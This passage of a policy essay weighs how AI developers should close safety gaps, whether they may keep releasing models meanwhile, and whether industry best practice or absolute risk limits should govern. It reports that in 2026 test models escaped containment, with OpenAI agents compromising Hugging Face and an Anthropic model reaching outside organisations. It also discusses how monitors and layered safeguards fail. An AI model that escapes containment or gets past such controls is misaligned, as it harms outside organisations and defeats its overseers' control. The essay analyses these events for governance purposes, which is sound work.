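| Disclosure | The regulator gets the full plan now; the public learns of the gap and the target date now, and the test result in April |
| If a date is missed | The developer deletes the weights from that site the next day, even if customers get slower service; only the board can grant an extension, and it must publish the reason |

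Within four days, the interim limits reduce the number of people who can take the weights acting alone from 120 to 6, though the developer still fails the requirement at two sites that hold the weights. Most of the 120 were at the research cluster, where researchers can probably use the model through an interface without access to its weights.

Repeating one login attempt 50 times would prove little, because an approval system that works once will usually work again. The more likely weakness is a route that bypasses it, such as an emergency account set up during an outage, so the test spreads its attempts over different routes.

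Now suppose the developer had written only this: "We are extending multi-person approval across our storage sites in 2027, prioritising the most sensitive systems." That statement could be true even if the number of unprotected sites rose. If the developer opened five more sites that year, four of them with the control, it could report that coverage had risen from 60% to 67% (10 of 15 sites), although the number of unprotected sites had gone up from four to five.

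The vague version has no milestones or dates, so an auditor couldn't show that the developer had fallen behind. It doesn't address the cause, so the problem can recur at new sites. In the meantime, the 120 people keep their access, and if one of them sold the weights in November, the developer could still claim to have been following its plan.

The dated plans for technical controls that companies promised the White House by 31 December could resemble either version.

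### Can a developer carry on while a gap is open?

The hardest question is whether a developer may keep training or releasing models before it has closed a gap. Anthropic has given both answers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. Version 3.4, the current policy as of early December 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

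The first argument for stopping is that the people who bear the risk haven't agreed to it and gain little from a release that comes a few weeks earlier. The second is that stopping gives the product team a reason to help fix the filter, because the model can't ship until the filter works. If the model ships anyway, the repair competes with work on the next product, and the gap may stay open for years.

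Anthropic's main argument for carrying on is that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone, the same reason it gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026. A company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down, but says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

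In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay only in limited cases. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing risks from its rivals, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

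In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. In his reading, the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether it is good. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did so because its misuse filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic gave its researchers six more weeks to develop new protections, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't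 satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

These decisions weaken the claim that a leading company can't stop at all, but they don't show that one would stop for a gap that takes two years to close, or when a rival is a week from overtaking it. Anthropic also chose the standard its filters must meet and will decide when they have met it.

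The argument about competitors is strong for some gaps and weak for others. Protection against the most capable states may take years and need government help, so a company that stopped until it had such protection could stop being competitive. But setting up two-person approval at four sites takes ten weeks, and a developer that refuses to limit anything for that long because of its rivals is mostly protecting its schedule. It is also awkward that every company can make this argument at once, each pointing to the others.

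Requiring a complete halt for every gap may also lead staff to avoid looking for gaps or to describe them as something milder. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its old thresholds. Requiring only a partial halt would reduce that temptation.

The limit should therefore match the gap. A developer with a weak misuse filter should hold back public release but could continue some internal research. A developer that can't contain its agents should stop the tests and internal uses where they could do harm, much as AISI did, because keeping the model off the market wouldn't be enough. If a model's weights are poorly protected, the developer should delete copies, restrict access, and wait to train a more capable model until it can store that model safely. Halting sales would do almost nothing to protect the weights, because thieves can steal a model that nobody is using.

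A sensible default would be to stop any activity that relies on the missing safeguard unless the developer can show that interim limits keep the risk acceptable. Someone other than the developer should judge that. Amodei is open to this kind of rule. CyberScoop reports that he would rather block the training and release of models without adequate safeguards than cap the computing power companies can use for AI research, because a block rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggests that Congress could let CAISSI, the federal centre that now runs voluntary tests, decide when a pause is warranted. A rule that bound every American developer would greatly weaken the argument that pausing lets domestic competitors get ahead, though it wouldn't bind developers in China.

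## Is following best practice enough?

Following best practice is probably not enough to keep frontier AI safe, because the benchmark only compares a developer with other developers. If the whole industry's safeguards are weak, the developer with the best ones meets the benchmark and may still be dangerous.

Suppose the industry's best monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions a company's AI agents attempt. If the agents attempt 1,000 a year, 100 succeed. If the next generation attempts 10,000, then 1,000 succeed, even though the monitor is still the best available. An absolute limit might allow one success a year. A developer that couldn't meet that limit would have to use its agents less, however well it compared with its rivals.

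METR (2025) similarly says that its own template framework, which draws mainly on the EU Code, doesn't make the risks acceptable. The template may not fully comply with the Code, so this doesn't prove that complying with the Code isn't enough.

### The tugboats without radios

Courts dealt with this problem long before AI. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed the weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Many tug companies didn't supply radios at the time.

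In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not providing radios, even though most tug owners didn't provide them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a careful company usually does what most companies do. But he wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what safety requires. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so a careful owner would have had one.

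The ruling is a little narrower than its reputation suggests. Hand found that the industry had no settled custom, because some tugs had radios and some didn't, so he didn't strictly need to overrule one. American courts have nevertheless adopted the broader principle that following custom is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not conclusive proof. SB 813 gives AI audits much the same weight in Californian lawsuits.

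Medicine is the main exception, since American courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do. AI developers might want the same treatment, but doctors' customs come from licensed professionals with long experience of treating patients, and frontier developers have nothing similar.

Negligence law also has the disadvantage that a court normally decides what a company should have done only after someone has suffered harm.

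### When can a company stop adding safeguards?

British safety law applies before an accident. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, starts from "relevant good practice", the precautions it recognises as satisfying the law for a particular hazard. HSE warns that even a universal industry practice may not be good practice. HSE's test is stricter than the EU Code's definition of best practice, which relies on what developers themselves accept.

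Following relevant good practice is usually enough for a familiar hazard. A company facing a new or very large hazard may have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that supporting every roadway would be too expensive, but it lost because it hadn't shown that the cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk.

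As a formula, a company can leave out a safeguard only if

*C* > *D* × *r* × *H*

where *C* is the safeguard's cost, *r* is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and *H* is the harm the accident would do, in money. *D* is the disproportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set *D* at 1, but British law requires it to be higher, so that doubtful cases favour safety.

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill ten people, and analysts value each life at £2 million, so *H* is £20 million. A new shut-off valve costs £300,000 and reduces the chance of an explosion over the plant's remaining life from 0.25% to 0.05%. The reduction, *r*, is 0.2 percentage points, which makes the benefit £40,000. If *D* is 3, the company would have to spend up to £120,000, so it could leave the valve out. If *D* is 10, the limit is £400,000 and the company must install the valve.

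HSE hasn't fixed a value for *D*, though its guidance discusses factors from 2 to 10, with the highest for large risks to the public. People can therefore disagree about what the duty requires, but the formula doesn't include what rivals do, so a company can't leave out the valve just because nobody else has one.

HSE also treats some risks as intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them. In 2001 it proposed that accidents killing 50 or more people at once should have a probability no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 defines catastrophes at a similar scale, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but sets no limit on their probability.

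### The same test for an AI company

Suppose a frontier developer could isolate its internal agents much better for $50 million a year. The incident it fears would do $10 billion of damage, and a regulator has set *D* at 10. Whether the developer should adopt the new isolation then depends on how much it would reduce the yearly risk of that incident.

| Reduction in yearly risk | Benefit | Most the developer must spend | Required at $50 million? |
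|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 billion | Yes |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about a risk like this, so a developer could probably find one who supported the answer it wanted. But the experts only have to judge whether the safeguard would reduce the risk by more than 1 in 2,000, which is the break-even point. That is still hard, though much easier than estimating the risk itself.

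The break-even point also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the damage were $1 trillion, it would be 1 in 200,000, so the developer would have to adopt almost any safeguard that plausibly helped. Some people will find this excessive, because a speculative enough disaster could justify nearly any expense, while others will think it is about right for a company whose product could kill millions.

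The test can show which safeguards are worth adding, but a developer could add them all and still have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. HSE therefore needs a separate limit on the remaining risk.

### Did the benchmarks fail in 2026?

The clearest practical evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when models from two developers reached systems outside their tests. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had published safety frameworks and signed the EU Code.

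One explanation is that the benchmarks left out containment, which means keeping a model under test away from other people's systems. The nine elements that METR found across company policies include testing a model's full abilities and protecting its weights from theft, but not containment. A company could therefore have had all nine without a serious plan to contain its models.

OpenAI followed recognised good practice by running its tests with reduced safeguards, so that it could measure the full cyber risk. But a model with fewer safeguards is more dangerous if it escapes the test environment, so following this practice without better isolation can increase the risk.

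The other explanation is that the companies didn't follow the benchmarks they had. The EU Code covers loss of control and risks during development, so a developer that assessed those risks properly should have considered escapes. The Commission's investigations may show whether either company did. OpenAI hadn't simply ignored the problem, since it had controls meant to isolate its models, but the agents got past them because they were too weak for the model it was testing.

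Both explanations are probably partly right, but the first seems more important. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar failure in the same month, although it has no product to sell and specialises in testing dangerous models. A careful public body and two leading companies made much the same mistake, so common practice has probably fallen behind. More specific guidance on containment and incidents mostly came afterwards, in October.

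OpenAI similarly argues that the incidents show why the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards. This argument could still be right even though it benefits OpenAI, which looks better if the incidents are blamed on industry standards rather than on its own failures.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from public documents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups complained that the public and lawmakers have no meaningful way to tell whether companies follow best practice or even their own commitments. In a letter sent the same month, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked Britain's AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. Better enforcement could help if the companies broke their commitments, but if they kept them and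 the incidents happened anyway, the commitments themselves need to change.

### Relaxing safeguards because a rival does

Some safety policies make the standard even more relative by letting a company lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

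Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that whether it adopted some measures would depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

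The companies argue that a safeguard protects people much less when criminals can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a criminal can use a rival's unprotected model to design a weapon, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may only send the criminal to the rival. The careful company also loses customers, and with them some of its influence over how the industry develops.

This argument is reasonable for one company's decision, but it fails when several companies use it. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and every other company that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.3 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that it adds less than the existing risk. If four companies relax their safeguards, the total reaches about 2.2%, more than double the original risk.

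The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a toxin, a second chatbot that does so adds relatively little danger. But if a rival's agents sometimes attack outside systems, another company's uncontrolled agents are a separate source of attacks, and they do almost as much harm as they would if the rival's agents were well contained.

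Critics also worry that a company would have to judge a rival's safeguards mostly from outside and would have a commercial reason to think badly of them. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful check because the rival could dispute OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk is weaker because it assesses that risk itself. Under Hand's rule, a tug owner couldn't escape liability by pointing out that other tugs had no radios, and it isn't obvious why an AI developer should be able to escape it by pointing to its rivals.

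### Three proposals for limits that don't depend on rivals

The British, American and company proposals of late 2026 would all move away from comparing developers with one another, but none yet contains a number for acceptable risk.

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps, starting with the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Putting this gap first makes sense, because a power to stop a model is hard to use fairly until someone has decided what justifies stopping it.

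The committee also suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This duty could work much like the 1974 Act, which leaves the choice of precautions largely to the employer but lets a regulator and the courts judge the result. Parliament would have to add a qualification such as "reasonably practicable", because no developer can prevent every harm. The committee notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It is collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

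The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026, no named author) would have the government define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards match its level.

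Biosafety levels are one of the proposal's two main templates. A laboratory that works with the Ebola virus needs the strictest containment, even if every other laboratory in the country is careless. Similarly, an AI model at the top hazard level would need the top safeguards even if no developer had them yet, in which case nobody could build it. This is the main difference from best practice, which at least one developer can always meet.

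The agencies could probably write sensible categories within six months, but testing which safeguards are strong enough for each category would take longer.

OpenAI's proposal is the most surprising because it would restrict OpenAI itself. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, describes a series of thresholds at which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The limits could rise as confidence in safety improved and people's own abilities grew.

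The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and would build on OpenAI's existing promise not to accept a further loss of monitorability after GPT-6 Astra. But according to the same summary, the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass. A developer could therefore support the idea now and argue later that its model was below the threshold.

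OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, is hard to improve by accident, and tends to fall steadily as models get better.

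Comparing perplexity scores between two companies is harder, because the scores depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into pieces. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger directly. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network, especially if one company had trained its model more heavily on hacking afterwards. Perplexity probably works better as a trigger for closer testing than as a safety limit.

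Developers would also have to agree on pacing. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. ARI and its fellow signatories would avoid that negotiation by having the government set mandatory standards, though a government can overrule reluctant companies only within its own territory.

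### Can anyone limit a risk that nobody has measured?

The main objection to an absolute limit is that frontier AI has never caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases.

Defenders of best practice think this is a good reason to keep a relative standard for now. An auditor can already check whether a developer uses the best monitor currently known, while an estimate such as "1 in 50,000 a year" might be little more than a guess. A wrong estimate could also do harm if executives or regulators trusted it and stopped looking for problems.

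Defenders of absolute limits can reply that other industries have set limits for accidents too rare to observe. Aviation regulators, for example, expect the failure of an aircraft system to cause a catastrophe no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for billions of hours before selling it, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several would fail together.

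This works much less well for AI, because its safeguards may all fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, only 1 attack in a million gets past all three. But if 1 attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, about 1 in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many. A filter and a monitor built from the same underlying model could easily share such a weakness.

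Nuclear power is perhaps a better precedent, because its early risk estimates were also poor. A large American study in 1975 estimated the chance of a serious reactor accident from the failure rates of parts and operators. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The accident involved a small leak and operator mistakes, both of which the study had treated as important sources of risk. Although its final numbers deserved little trust, the study had identified real dangers by working through how an accident could happen.

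AI developers could likewise use wide ranges for their risk estimates and show their reasoning. A range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 would be enough to reject a model if the limit were 1 in a million. If the limit fell inside the range, the developer would know which assumptions mattered most and could investigate those first.

Hazard levels partly avoid the problem, because they depend mainly on how bad an accident could be and less on how likely it is. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the effects of a release could reach. AI has no comparable quantity to measure, so a regulator would have to rely on capability tests. These tests can miss abilities, and a model may become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools. The usual answer is to put a model in the higher category whenever tests can't rule out that it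 belongs there, as OpenAI has sometimes done with its own thresholds.

A limit for each model also wouldn't limit the total risk. If every model had to stay below a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, 100 models at that limit would together create a risk of about 1% a year. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would have to lower each model's limit as the number of models grew, or cap the number of models.

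Much of the disagreement is about whether developers or the public should bear the burden of uncertainty. A best-practice rule lets a developer release a model once it has used the accepted methods, and the public bears whatever risk remains. An absolute limit requires the developer to wait until it can show that the risk is low enough. Critics say that an absolute limit amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that a catastrophe won't happen.

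Requiring proof of safety before release needn't amount to a ban if the developer can release a model in stages. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients. A developer could offer a model to a few hundred vetted customers, monitor them closely, and add more as evidence accumulated. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back if the early evidence is bad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap. Such releases are probably the strongest case for requiring proof beforehand.
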